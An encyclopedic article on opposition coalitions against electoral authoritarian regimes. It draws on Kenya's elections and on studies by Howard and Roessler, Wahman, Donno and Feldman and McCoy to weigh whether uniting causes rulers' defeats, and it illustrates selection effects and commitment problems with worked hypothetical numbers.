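# Opposition coalitions that defeated electoral authoritarian regimes

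## Elections that authoritarian rulers can lose

An electoral authoritarian regime is a government that holds multiparty elections but manipulates them heavily in its own favour. Voters can still, in principle, replace the person who actually rules, and occasionally they do. Rulers or ruling parties lost in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991, Serbia in 2000 and Kenya in 2002. Several of the winners were coalitions of parties that had competed with one another for years, and political scientists still disagree about how much the alliances contributed to the victories.

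More people live under this form of government than under any other. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden uses the term "electoral autocracies" for roughly the same category. In 2025 there were 57 of them, with 3.8 billion inhabitants, according to a summary of V-Dem's yearly data by the analysis site Re: Russia. Another 35 countries, with 2.3 billion people, were closed autocracies. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute found that 41 percent of the world's population lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic, up from 9 percent in 2005.

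### Competitive and hegemonic regimes

Authoritarian rulers who hold elections vary greatly in their risk of losing them. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) describe regimes in which opposition parties use elections to compete seriously for power, but the government gains a large advantage by abusing the state. They call these regimes competitive authoritarian and count 33 of them in 1995. In a hegemonic regime, the same institutions exist on paper, but the government bars serious candidates, stops its opponents from campaigning, or falsifies results so massively that the official figures bear almost no relation to how people voted. Their examples are Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War. Officials in a competitive regime, unlike those in a hegemonic one, have to worry about losing as the vote approaches.

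Levitsky and Way class hegemonic regimes with full dictatorships, whereas Wahman (2012), in *Uniting Against Autocrats*, treats competitive authoritarianism as one part of a wider category, electoral authoritarianism. The wider category is more convenient here, though Wahman still excludes Iran, where an unelected Guardian Council holds final power and no election can remove it. The boundary with democracy is a matter of judgement. Botswana counts its votes fairly cleanly, yet Levitsky and Way class it as competitive authoritarian because the ruling party had such a large advantage in money and media. Wahman cites Botswana as a country that may be democratic even though its ruling party had never lost.

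### Why a ruler would run the risk

After 1989 many authoritarian rulers had little choice but to allow multiparty elections. The end of the Cold War cut off the subsidies that both superpowers had paid to friendly dictatorships, and in 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would tie future aid to democratization and human rights. In sub-Saharan Africa the number of legal one-party states fell from 29 in 1989 to none in 1994. The pressure worked quickly in Kenya, where donors suspended $350 million in new aid in November 1991 and President Daniel arap Moi legalized opposition parties within weeks, as Brown recounts in *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa* (2001). But donors mostly wanted elections and were far less insistent on free media or neutral courts, so rulers still had many ways to tilt elections in their favor.

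Elections also help the ruler. Wahman summarises four functions of elections that the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni found in Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed for most of the twentieth century. Elections gave the party an orderly way to share out posts among its own politicians. Big victories showed ambitious members that they had no future outside the party. The leadership could see from the returns where its support was real, and seats in parliament gave opponents a reason to stay off the streets. Wahman also cites a finding by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski that autocrats who allow contested elections stay in office significantly longer than those who do not, although secure rulers may be more willing to allow them.

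But some of these benefits depend on a real contest. Rulers learn very little about public opinion from a vote they cannot lose. So they keep holding elections that are safe while their support is strong but can be lost when it collapses. They must then either steal the election openly, and face unrest and isolation abroad, or accept the result. Abolishing elections is rarely an attractive alternative. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, written nearly two decades after they introduced the concept, Levitsky and Way argue that such regimes persist even though Western pressure has waned, partly because the alternatives to multiparty elections lack legitimacy almost everywhere.

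### How rulers tilt the vote

Much of the manipulation happens long before polling day. Levitsky and Way document that private television stations in Peru under President Alberto Fujimori took up to $1.5 million a month from the state intelligence service to limit their coverage of the opposition. Ruling parties also use public money for their campaigns, and Mexico's PRI reportedly drew $1 billion in illicit state finance in the early 1990s. Prosecutors enforce real laws selectively. When the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky began to finance opposition groups in Russia in 2003, the government jailed him on tax charges and seized his company's property.

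Rulers can also manipulate constituency maps. Gerrymandering in the strict sense means drawing a boundary so that an unwelcome group ends up in the minority. Foeken and Dietz (2000), in *Of ethnicity, manipulation and observation*, doubt that this mattered much in Kenya, where most districts were ethnically uniform. The authorities there instead gave friendly areas more seats. North Eastern Province, a stronghold of the ruling Kenya African National Union (KANU), had 10 seats for 141,000 registered voters in 1992; Nairobi, which favoured the opposition, had 8 seats for 674,000. A vote in the north-east therefore counted about six times as much as one in the capital. KANU won 100 of the 188 elected seats with between 30 and 34 percent of the vote.

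Rulers tend to turn to outright fraud last, and in competitive regimes it has limits. Levitsky and Way put the fraud in Ukraine's 2004 presidential election at about 10 percent of the vote, enough to change the result but not to make voting pointless. An opposition is in a much better position if it wins by more than the ruler can plausibly steal.

Political scientists disagree about how to judge the fairness of these elections. Andreas Schedler, whose "menu of manipulation" Wahman adopts, compares the conditions of a democratic election to numbers multiplied together, where a single zero makes the product zero. A serious violation of one condition makes the election undemocratic, however well the others are met. Wahman accepts this but argues that undemocratic elections can be more or less unfair. In Belarus in 2001, the government controlled the media, the electoral commission and the count,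 and opponents faced harassment and murder. In Mexico in 1997, there was no major fraud, but the ruling party had far more money to spend. Neither contest was fair, but the Mexican opposition faced a much easier task.

### What opposition parties can agree on

A pre-electoral coalition is an agreement that parties make before the vote, rather than a bargain over ministries afterwards. Wahman uses the political scientist Sona Golder's definition, which covers parties that announce they will govern together and parties that run under one name with joint lists or agreed nominations.

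The form of an opposition coalition depends largely on the office at stake. Only one person can be president, so parties that want the presidency have to agree on a joint candidate, as Kenya's did with Mwai Kibaki in 2002. Where party lists win seats in proportion to their votes, allies can run a joint list. Where each constituency elects a single member, they can divide the constituencies between them, with each party standing aside where an ally is stronger. A joint presidential candidacy requires the greatest sacrifice from politicians, because every leader but one must give up the chance to become president.

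Dividing constituencies among opposition parties can also achieve less than expected. Brown counts only about 10 constituencies where rival opposition candidates clearly let KANU win in Kenya's 1992 election. Without those seats KANU would have had 90, but the constitution let Moi appoint 12 more members from his own party, which would have given it a majority of 102 in the 200-seat house.

### Kenya 1992 and the trouble with adding up votes

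The presidential race looked much more winnable. The Forum for the Restoration of Democracy (FORD), the movement that had led the campaign for multiparty politics, split before the election between Kenneth Matiba and Oginga Odinga. Kibaki, a former vice-president, ran separately for the Democratic Party. Kenyan law did not require a majority, and Moi won with 36.3 percent. Matiba had 26.0 percent, Kibaki 19.5 and Odinga 17.5, and four minor candidates shared the remaining 0.7.

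The three main rivals together had 62.9 percent, so a joint candidate would have beaten Moi easily if all their voters had backed that candidate. The table shows the result at lower rates of loyalty, first assuming that the disappointed voters stay at home and then that they switch to Moi.

| Rivals' voters who follow the joint candidate | The rest stay at home | The rest vote for Moi |
|---|---|---|
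| All | Joint 62.9%, Moi 36.3% | Joint 62.9%, Moi 36.3% |
| Three quarters | Joint 56.0%, Moi 43.1% | Joint 47.2%, Moi 52.1% |
| Half | Joint 45.9%, Moi 53.0% | Joint 31.5%, Moi 67.8% |

A joint candidate who lost a quarter of the three rivals' combined vote would still have won if those voters abstained, but would have lost if they all switched to Moi. The candidate needed about 58 percent of the rivals' voters in the first case and about 79 percent in the second. In practice, one of the three would have been the candidate and would have kept most of his own supporters, which would have helped. If Matiba had kept all of his, he would have needed 28 percent of Kibaki's and Odinga's voters if the rest stayed home, or 64 percent if the rest voted for Moi.

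Supporters of the opposition leaders might not have followed them into an alliance. Most Kenyans voted with their ethnic group, and the largest, the Kikuyu, made up only 21 percent of the population. *Ethnicity In The Electoral Process* (Oyugi 1997) describes politicians who stirred up ethnic feeling to protect their own narrow interests, and ordinary voters who followed them. Matiba and Kibaki were both Kikuyu; Odinga was Luo. Brown argues that many Kikuyu supporters of FORD would have gone to Kibaki if Odinga had led a united FORD, and that some opposition voters would have found Moi less of a risk than domination by a large rival group. On this view, only an alliance of all three opposition leaders might have won the presidency.

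Foeken and Dietz are far more confident. They write that a united opposition would easily have won, and that any combination of the main opposition parties would have had more votes than Moi. Every combination did have more votes on paper, but Kibaki and Odinga together led Moi by only about 32,000, a lead that would have vanished if 2 percent of their voters had stayed home. All three opposition candidates together had a comfortable lead and a good chance of outpolling Moi, though their combined 62.9 percent of the vote exaggerates that chance.

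Outpolling Moi was also not enough to win, because a constitutional amendment of August 1992 required the winner to take at least 25 percent of the vote in five of the eight provinces. Moi reached that threshold in exactly five, Matiba in three, Kibaki in two and Odinga in one, so none of the three challengers could have won alone, even with more votes nationally than Moi. A joint candidate who kept all the rivals' voters would have reached it in every province. One who kept half of them in each province would still have reached it in five, though ethnic voting makes such an even spread unlikely.

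Vote arithmetic also assumes that the government's behaviour would not have changed. Brown, drawing on a detailed history of the election by David Throup and Charles Hornsby, thinks KANU would have rigged as much as it needed to and would not have handed over power in any case. This is impossible to prove, because Moi never had to go that far. Still, the possibility means that even a convincing estimate of how Kenyans would have voted cannot establish who would have governed.

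### More votes, a new government, a different regime

An opposition can do better at the polls without removing the ruler. In 1997 Kenya's opposition parties, still divided, held KANU to a four-seat majority, but Moi remained president. In a turnover, the ruling leader or party loses and leaves office. Democratization means fairer elections, protected liberties and a state that no longer campaigns for whoever runs it. Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, use the term "liberalizing electoral outcome" for an election that yields a markedly less authoritarian government. Wahman objects that democracy ratings tend to rise in the year of any turnover, so part of the apparent liberalization is only the defeat itself.

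The two differed widely in Ukraine. During the 1994 presidential campaign, the government temporarily closed a television station that supported the challenger, Leonid Kuchma. Kuchma won and disbanded the council that supervised broadcasting, on the ground that his predecessor had appointed it improperly. By the time he left office in 2004, his own government was censoring the media heavily, and his administration was sending the main channels written orders on how to report events. Wahman does not think such a reversal requires a change in beliefs. An opposition party wants neutral institutions because it would win more often under them, but once in office it inherits institutions that favor it.

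Electoral reform can also come before an opposition victory. Mexico reformed its electoral institutions in 1996, and the PRI lost the presidency in 2000. In Wahman's interpretation, a fairer system made the turnover possible.

Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from 1990 to 2008. In 10 of them, the rulers or their chosen successors stayed in power. In another 10, the rulers lost power at least once, but the governments that replaced them were not democratic. The remaining 15 democratized, and all of them had a turnover in power. The standard for democratization was loose, because a country qualified if it was democratic at the end of 2008, however recently it had become so. The 15 include Macedonia, which Levitsky and Way class as competitive authoritarian until 2007.

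## Do coalitions cause defeats or only accompany them?

In several cross-national studies, opposition parties that unite before an authoritarian election win more often than those that stay divided, although the studies define unity and victory differently. Researchers disagree about why. An alliance may cause the ruler's defeat, or rival parties may find it easier to unite against a ruler who is already likely to lose.

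Whether coalitions cause defeats matters to organisations that promote democracy abroad, which, Wahman notes, have made coalition-building one of their main strategies in electoral authoritarian regimes. If coalitions form mostly because rulers are already weak, persuading parties to form one against a strong ruler will achieve little.

### The case for coalitions

Howard and Roessler provided the first evidence from a large number of elections. They used a "nested" design, comparing competitive authoritarian regimes statistically to find the factors associated with a liberalizing electoral outcome, and studying Kenya closely to trace how those factors worked. An opposition coalition was the strongest predictor. They argue that allied parties can pool their resources and so mount a more credible challenge. Howard and Roessler put great weight on the choices of opposition leaders. This conclusion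 is encouraging for the opposition, because politicians can decide to cooperate but can do little about their country's wealth or history before the next election.

*Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Donno 2013) examined elections held between 1990 and 2007. Competitive authoritarian regimes were more likely than hegemonic ones to become democratic, but only when they faced pressure from opposition coalitions or from foreign governments or organisations that made benefits such as aid conditional on democratic reform. The same pressure made no comparable difference in hegemonic regimes. Donno also tested whether competitive regimes democratized more often because their rulers lost office more often, because they ran cleaner elections, or because they were already liberalizing. None of these explained the gap.

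In *Do Electoral Coalitions Facilitate Democratic Consolidation in Africa?* (2011), Danielle Resnick examined every opposition coalition formed in the continent's electoral democracies since 2000 and found that they rarely defeated the incumbent. This result is less encouraging than those of the other studies but doesn't contradict them, because a coalition can double an opposition's chances of winning and still leave it likely to lose.

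For *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Feldman and McCoy (2024) gathered all 448 elections for a head of state or government between 2013 and mid-2023. They kept the 80 in which democracy had clearly declined under the ruling leader or party. Oppositions won 50 percent of these elections when they formed a full coalition, 13 percent when they formed a partial one and 23 percent when they formed none.

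Feldman and McCoy define a coalition narrowly. A significant share of the opposition had to join forces to remove the ruler, and the alliance had to be unusual in some way, for instance because the partners were ideological enemies. Brazil's 2022 coalition qualified. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the left-wing Workers' Party, chose Geraldo Alckmin as his running mate, a centre-right politician he had beaten in the 2006 presidential election. A routine pact between like-minded parties would not have qualified, so some of the oppositions that Feldman and McCoy class as having no coalition may have had an ordinary one.

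The 13 percent is puzzling, because if unity wins elections, a partial coalition should do better than none. Feldman and McCoy's other results suggest why it did worse. They measure decline with V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and call it severe when a country has lost at least 0.30 under its current ruler. In the five countries with severe decline (Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela), the opposition lost every election. Yet a third of those elections had a full coalition and another third had a partial one, while only about one in ten elections in mildly declining countries had a full coalition. Attempts at unity were therefore most common where the opposition always lost. A partial coalition may also be a sign of poor prospects, since parties are reluctant to join an alliance they expect to lose.

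In countries with mild or moderate decline, oppositions with a full coalition won about three times as often as those without one, compared with about twice as often in the whole sample. Oppositions can also win after severe decline. Poland's score had fallen by 0.42 when its governing party lost in October 2023, a few months after the data ended. The Polish opposition parties had a formal pact for the senate, but they formed their coalition in the more powerful lower house only after the vote.

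All these percentages rest on few elections. Feldman and McCoy also grouped the 80 contests by press freedom, and at most about a quarter of the contests in any group had a full coalition, so there were at most about 20 full coalitions. Even if there were 20 and 10 of them won, the margin of error would run from about 27 to 73 percent. The 23 percent for divided oppositions also has a margin of error.

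### How often rulers lose anyway

A success rate of 50 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often rulers lose in general. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party sought re-election while democracy was eroding. The ruling side lost 30 of them, or 29 percent. Rulers lost 22 of 54 elections (41 percent) in countries that were still democracies, and 8 of 51 (16 percent) in autocracies. Feldman and McCoy similarly found that oppositions won 13 percent of elections in the countries with the lowest scores for liberal democracy.

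Both datasets mix authoritarian regimes with democracies in decline. Feldman and McCoy include the United States in 2020 and the Czech Republic in 2018 alongside Belarus and Venezuela. If an opposition in an autocracy used the overall 29 percent to estimate its chances, its estimate would be nearly double the real figure.

The samples also leave out many of the regimes that matter most here. A ruler who has been equally repressive for thirty years has not presided over a decline, so he appears in neither dataset. Feldman and McCoy also exclude countries that became more repressive after starting out as closed autocracies. Howard and Roessler, Donno, and Wahman selected elections held under authoritarian regimes. Their results apply more directly to an opposition facing an entrenched ruler, although their data are older.

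In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes count leaders instead of elections. They identify 27 episodes since 1999 in which elected leaders eroded democracy. Six of those leaders (22 percent) lost a bid for re-election, most recently Viktor Orbán in Hungary in April 2026, and another six left because of term limits. Some leaders won several elections before they lost or left, so the chance of defeat at any one election was lower than 22 percent. Corrales and Stokes include only countries that were democratic to begin with, so their figure is a poor guide to countries where the ruler inherited an authoritarian state.

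### Do coalitions form because rulers are weak?

Wahman (2012) reassessed Howard and Roessler's argument in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, using 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries from 1973 to 2004. Oppositions that coordinated were indeed more likely to win. Democracy also seemed to improve after elections with a coalition, but the improvement was short-lived and came mostly where the opposition had won. Much of the apparent gain was therefore the rise in democracy ratings that usually comes with a turnover. In separate work, Wahman found no clear difference in democratic performance between newly elected and re-elected governments.

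Wahman attributes most of the democratic benefit of coalitions to turnover, but Donno found that turnover did not explain why competitive regimes democratized more often than hegemonic ones. These findings are in tension but not strictly incompatible, because Wahman compares oppositions that coordinated with those that did not, while Donno compares types of regime. Coalitions could work mainly by winning elections, and pressure on a competitive regime could still produce reforms when the ruler survives.

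Wahman's second, more fundamental objection is that parties do not form coalitions at random. Wahman found coordinated oppositions in only about a fifth of the 111 competitive authoritarian elections he studied. A coalition was more likely when conditions favoured an opposition victory and when the opposition parties had a policy programme distinct from the government's. Both factors mattered more than the electoral rules. If parties mostly unite against vulnerable rulers, those rulers would have lost more often than others even without a coalition. Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik, who studied elections in post-communist countries, raise the same doubt.

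The political scientist Nicolas van de Walle describes coalition formation as a "tipping game", which Wahman considers similar to his own account. A politician outside the government can join an opposition alliance or stay on good terms with the ruler, who has jobs and contracts to hand out. Joining makes sense only if the alliance has a fair chance of winning, which depends on how many others join. Nobody wants to join first while the ruler looks secure. Once the ruler looks vulnerable, a few politicians join, victory becomes more likely, and others follow.

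A made-up example shows how sudden the change can be. Suppose that five opposition leaders will give up the ruler's favours only for a minimum chance of victory, which is 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 percent respectively. Every leader who joins adds 10 points to the alliance's chances. Against a very strong ruler the chance starts at zero, so the least demanding leader would raise it only to 10 percent and stays out. Agreeing to join together would not help, because all five would have a 50 percent chance and the most demanding leader wants 55. Without that leader the other four would have 40 percent, but one of them wants 45. Each smaller alliance also falls short of what its most demanding member wants, so nobody joins.

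Now suppose an economic crisis raises the opposition's starting chance of winning to 5 percent. The first leader to join raises it to 15 percent, which is just enough to make joining worthwhile. The second raises it to 25 percent, and so on until all five have joined and the alliance has a 55 percent chance. A five-point drop in the regime's strength therefore produces a full coalition where none would have formed.

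An observer of many such elections would find, much as Wahman did, that coalitions formed only against weakened rulers. Yet in this example the coalition accounts for 50 of the 55 points. The tipping game is a theory of when parties unite, and it is compatible with unity having a large effect, a small one or none.

Howard and Roessler use Kenya's 2002 election to show that an opposition can win by uniting, while Wahman uses it to argue that parties united because victory was already within reach. Wahman does not conclude that coalitions are useless. Parties would have little reason to form them if they gained nothing, and pooling resources or avoiding a split vote can help. It is still unclear how much of the difference in success rates comes from these benefits.

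### A false effect in numbers

In principle, rulers could lose more often to coalitions than to divided oppositions even if coalitions had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 elections, 40 involve weak rulers, who lose half the time, and 60 involve strong rulers, who lose a tenth of the time, whether or not the opposition unites. If coalitions form against 30 of the weak rulers and 10 of the strong ones, rulers would lose 16 of the 40 elections with a coalition (40%) and 10 of the 60 without one (about 17%).

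| | Elections with a coalition | Rulers who lost | Elections without a coalition | Rulers who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rulers | 30 | 15 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Strong rulers | 10 | 1 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| All rulers | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The first two rows each compare rulers of similar strength, and in both, rulers lost about as often without a coalition against them as with one. The bottom row combines weak and strong rulers. There, 40 percent of rulers who faced a coalition lost, compared with 17 percent of those who did not. The whole 23-point gap arises because coalitions faced weaker rulers.

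Any real effect of coalitions would add to the spurious one. Suppose a coalition raises a weak ruler's risk of losing from 50 to 70 percent and does not change a strong ruler's risk, roughly the pattern Donno's distinction between regimes would suggest. Coalitions would then win 22 of their 40 elections, or 55 percent, while divided oppositions would still win 17 percent. Of the 38-point gap, 15 points would be the average benefit of having a coalition and the other 23 would still be spurious.

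Researchers try to remove the illusion by controlling for the ruler's strength, which means comparing elections within the same row of the table. This works only as well as they can measure strength. If a researcher misjudged one ruler in five, calling some weak rulers strong and some strong rulers weak, the rulers classed as weak would lose 47 percent of elections against coalitions and 28 percent against divided oppositions. Those classed as strong would lose 27 and 12 percent. Most of the false effect would therefore remain, since coalitions do nothing in the table. Real measures of strength may well be less accurate than this. Politicians judge a ruler's prospects from rumours, private polls and conversations with wavering officials, little of which reaches a cross-national dataset, and Wahman concedes that some of the main variables in the study of 111 elections were hard to measure.

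Selection can also hide a real effect. Feldman and McCoy found that full coalitions were more common where democracy had declined severely, and the opposition lost every election in those cases. In such a sample, a raw comparison makes coalitions look less useful than they are. This need not contradict Wahman, because the two studies measure different things, and a ruler who has captured the courts and the media can still be unpopular. Feldman and McCoy suggest that unlikely partners come together when the danger is great and the next election looks like the last good chance to win. Danger makes coalitions more likely in hard contests, while the hope of winning makes them more likely in easier ones, and it is not obvious which tendency is stronger in any given sample.

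Repression may also cause both coalitions and defeats. Hern and Jacob distinguish visible acts, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing media outlets, from subtle ones, such as packing a court. Rulers who relied more on visible acts were more likely to lose, mainly in democracies. The same acts might also persuade rival parties to unite. In Feldman and McCoy's data, no opposition formed a full coalition where press freedom was satisfactory, but one in seven did where it was problematic and one in four where it was worse. A crackdown that angers voters and frightens party leaders could produce both a coalition and a defeat, even if the coalition did not contribute to the defeat.

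### Divided oppositions in Latin America

Some authoritarian regimes have given way to democracy while the opposition was split among several parties. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025), in *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions*, argue that scholars have overestimated how much such division hinders democratic transitions. They followed dictatorships in 20 Latin American countries from 1945 to 2010 (584 country-years) and estimated how the number of parties in the legislature affected the chance that the regime would end in a given year.

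The "effective number of parties" gives large parties more weight. If each party's share of the seats is *s*, the effective number is 1 / Σ*s*², so two parties with half the seats each give 2. One additional effective party multiplied the odds of a "top-down" transition, one begun by regime insiders, by 2.76. An increase of one standard deviation in the effective number, a typical amount of variation between cases, raised the probability of such a transition by more than 7 percentage points. That is a large effect, since regimes of any kind ended in only about 7 percent of the country-years.

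Skigin and Pérez-Liñán model a ruler who can either hold a free election or repress the opposition while granting it some seats. The opposition can accept the seats or revolt. Suppose it would win 60 percent of the seats in a free election, and a revolt would hurt it as much as losing 20 percent of them. The ruler can then prevent a revolt by granting it 40 percent. If repression hurts the ruler as much as losing 10 percent of the seats, the ruler ends up with 60 minus 10, or 50, which is better than the 40 that a free election would leave. If protest becomes easier, so that a revolt would hurt the opposition only as much as losing 5 percent, the ruler must grant it 55 percent and is left with 45 minus 10, or 35. A free election is now the better choice. In general, the ruler holds a free election once repression would hurt the ruler more than a revolt would hurt the opposition. This can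 happen without anyone miscalculating or the opposition uniting.

Brazil's military government tried to divide its opponents and lost power anyway. It had allowed only one opposition party. When that party became too successful, the government changed the rules in 1979 so that others could form. The effective number of opposition parties rose from 1.0 in 1978 to 2.6 in 1980. But the government's party kept shrinking, lost its majority in the lower house in 1982, and lost the indirect presidential election of 1985.

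Skigin and Pérez-Liñán also addressed the possibility that a regime already preparing to leave permits more parties, which would make the parties a symptom of the coming transition. They used an instrument, a variable that affects the number of parties but should have no other influence on the outcome. Their instrument was the electoral system before 1945, specifically whether it was proportional and how many seats each district had. Old rules can shape a party system for decades, but a dictator's troubles in the 1980s cannot have caused them. The estimated effect was larger with this method under two classifications of regimes, but statistically uncertain under a third. They also calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be at least five times as predictive as social unrest to explain the result away.

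This is a more careful causal design than a simple comparison of coalitions with divided oppositions, but it addresses a different claim. The outcome it measures is the end of a regime, whereas a coalition's immediate aim is to win an election. In some of the top-down transitions, a ruler or chosen successor lost an election and conceded, but many of the country-years had no contested election. The military governed in 55 percent of the country-years, and more than a quarter had no legislature.

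The effective number of parties also measures both the ruling party's weakness and the opposition's division. If a ruling party has 80 percent of the seats and a single opposition party has 20, the effective number is 1.47. If the ruling party falls to 60 percent and the opposition party rises to 40, the number rises to 1.92, though the opposition is as united as before. Splitting the opposition into two parties with 20 percent each raises it to 2.27. When Skigin and Pérez-Liñán included a separate measure of opposition fragmentation, it had no significant effect. Their results are therefore better evidence that a weak ruling party makes a transition likely than that a divided opposition does.

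Parties can sit separately in parliament and still back the same presidential candidate, so a legislature with five opposition parties does not necessarily mean that the opposition was divided in the presidential election. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán accept that a united bloc is presumably best at the polls and write that their evidence does not disprove the importance of coordination. They argue strongly against the idea that democratization must wait for a united opposition, but they barely challenge the narrower claim that uniting makes it easier to beat a ruler in an election.

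### What would settle the question

Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which oppositions form coalitions. Nobody can do this, and even a randomized study would need many elections. Suppose divided oppositions win 20 percent of the time, a coalition raises this to 35 percent, and one opposition in five unites, as in Wahman's sample of 111 elections. A study would then need more than 400 elections to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Wahman's larger dataset, which covers three decades, has 251.

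Researchers could replace random assignment with an instrument, a factor that changes the chance of a coalition without changing the ruler's strength. Good instruments are scarce. Electoral rules affect whether parties unite, but they also affect who wins with a given number of votes, and authoritarian rulers often write them to suit themselves. The sudden death of a party leader who had been blocking an agreement would be closer to random, but such events are rare, and a death can also bring sympathy votes or leave a party in disarray.

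Parliamentary elections offer more data, because the same opposition may agree on a single candidate in some constituencies and not in others. The ruler, the economy and the national mood are the same for both groups of constituencies, so a researcher could compare how results changed in each since the previous election. Parties will try hardest to agree on seats they think they can win, so the most useful cases would be those in which national leaders divided the constituencies by a fixed formula. This comparison could show how much it helps to avoid splitting the vote. It would miss the national effects of an alliance, such as new donors or defections from the ruling party, which reach every constituency at once.

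For presidential elections, the most promising comparison is between coalition talks that barely succeeded and talks that barely failed. A researcher would have to measure the ruler's strength before the talks began, using polls, economic conditions and recent local results, and then match elections in which the ruler looked equally vulnerable. Talks that collapsed over a personal quarrel would be more informative than those that collapsed because the partners had lost hope of winning. Repeated polls around the announcement of a joint candidate could show whether the partners' supporters followed their leaders, stayed home or switched to the ruler.

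A study of whether coalitions cause defeats should measure vote shares as well as defeats. A coalition that raises the opposition's share from 35 to 48 percent has had a large effect even if the ruler stays in power. *When you come at the king* (Samet 2024) finds that coalitions can raise vote shares considerably but also carry risks. If a ruler responds to a united opposition by stealing more votes, however, the published result will understate the coalition's effect, and only an independent count could reveal the difference.

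## Why rival opposition parties often refuse to unite

Divided oppositions have repeatedly let rulers win with a minority of the vote. *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections* (Gandhi 2008) lists 21 presidential elections between 1946 and 2002 in which the regime's candidate faced several challengers and received less than half the vote. In South Korea in 1987, the military government's candidate, Roh Tae Woo, won with 36 percent. The two main opposition candidates, Kim Dae Jung and Kim Young Sam, received 54 percent between them, but neither would stand aside for the other. Such a refusal hurts the opposition as a whole but can be sensible for the leader who would have to withdraw.

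### The choice facing a party leader

Suppose an ally asks a party leader to drop out of a presidential race in return for a senior post. The leader should accept if

*p* × *s* × *k* > *a*

*p* is the chance that the joint candidate wins and takes office, *s* is the share of office promised, and *k* is the chance that the winner keeps the promise. *a* is what the leader would give up by standing aside instead of running alone. It may include seats in parliament, leadership of the leader's own voters, a deal with the ruler after the election and some chance of winning outright.

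Moi won Kenya's 1997 election with 40 percent of the vote, according to *Policy Blind Coalitions* (Wahman 2011). Kibaki had 31 percent, Raila Odinga, the son of Oginga Odinga, had 11, and two other challengers had about 8 each. Suppose Kibaki had asked Odinga to withdraw, with the following invented values. The presidency and everything it controls are worth 100 points, and Kibaki offers Odinga posts worth 30. Running alone would bring Odinga 5 points in seats and standing among Luo voters, plus a one-in-three chance of a deal with Moi worth 9, for an expected total of 8.

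| Chance of joint victory | Chance that Kibaki keeps the promise | Value of joining | Value of running alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.4 | 8 | Run alone |
| 20% | 100% | 6.0 | 8 | Run alone |
| 60% | 40% | 7.2 | 8 | Run alone |
| 60% | 80% | 14.4 | 8 | Join |

Even a perfectly reliable promise from Kibaki would not justify Odinga joining him against a strong ruler. If the ruler is weak, Odinga should join if the promise is at least about 45 percent reliable. Most authoritarian rulers win, so the low chance of victory is usually the first obstacle to a coalition. Even if a coalition doubled the 16 percent rate of defeat that Hern and Jacob found in autocracies, Odinga would need to be about 83 percent sure that Kibaki would keep his promise. Once the ruler is visibly weak, Odinga's decision depends on how reliable that promise is.

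Odinga ran alone in 1997 and benefited from it. Moi needed a broader base after the election and brought Odinga's party into the government, and in 2002 the party merged with KANU. *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng 2021) treats such co-optation as one way rulers prevent a strong opposition from emerging. Kalonzo Musyoka's party made a similar calculation in 2007, when Kibaki was president. One of its members of parliament told Wahman that the party expected no clear winner, did not want to be anyone's number two, and planned to win as many seats as it could and bargain afterwards. Musyoka came third with 9 percent, and his party's roughly 17 seats made it a key player.

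### Promises that a president can break

The doubt about whether a winner will keep a promise is a commitment problem. In Gandhi's version, opposition leader A will run for president and offers a ministry to B, the leader of another party. B would be the junior partner, but a ministry is better than nothing, so envy alone should not prevent a deal. But once A is president, A may no longer need B. Many constitutions let presidents choose ministers without parliament's approval, dissolve the assembly or declare an emergency. A could keep B out of the cabinet, or even use an emergency as a pretext to ban B's party. A veto over legislation is less threatening, because A could use it to weaken B only slowly.

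The argument implies that distrust between opposition parties grows just as unity becomes useful. The parties have little to bargain over while the ruler looks immovable, but once they could win, they have to worry about which of them will hold the ruler's powers over the others.

Gandhi tested this on presidential elections from 1946 to 2002, treating a defection from the ruling party as a sign that the regime might yield. Gandhi reads the results as preliminary support for the commitment problem. The logic may still be right, but the results seem to point the other way. In elections with a defection, the strongest challenger won a larger share of the vote where the president had more freedom to dissolve the assembly. If fear of a powerful president kept the opposition divided, that share should have been smaller. The number of opposition candidates showed no clear relationship with presidential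 powers.

Allies can try to make their promises more believable. Kenya's opposition parties reportedly had an understanding in 2002 that they would reduce the president's powers after the election. Gandhi asks why anyone should have trusted it, since the winner would be free to abandon the reform. Musikari Kombo, one of the negotiators, told Wahman that Kibaki had cited his old age and said he would serve only one term, which would have let his partners hope to succeed him. Kibaki ran again in 2007. A later Kenyan law required parties to file their coalition agreements with a registrar and created a tribunal to hear complaints about broken ones.

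Parliamentary government protects coalition allies better than presidential government does. A prime minister who cheats an ally can lose the majority, while an elected president stays in office without the ally's support.

### When shared policy makes up for a weak promise

Parties that care about policy have another reason to unite. If an ally with similar views becomes president, they get some of the laws they want even if they never get the ministries. Adding this policy gain, *v*, changes the condition to *p* × (*s* × *k* + *v*) > *a*. In the third row of the table, where Odinga narrowly preferred to run alone, a policy gain of 5 points would raise the value of joining from 7.2 to 10.2, enough to make him join.

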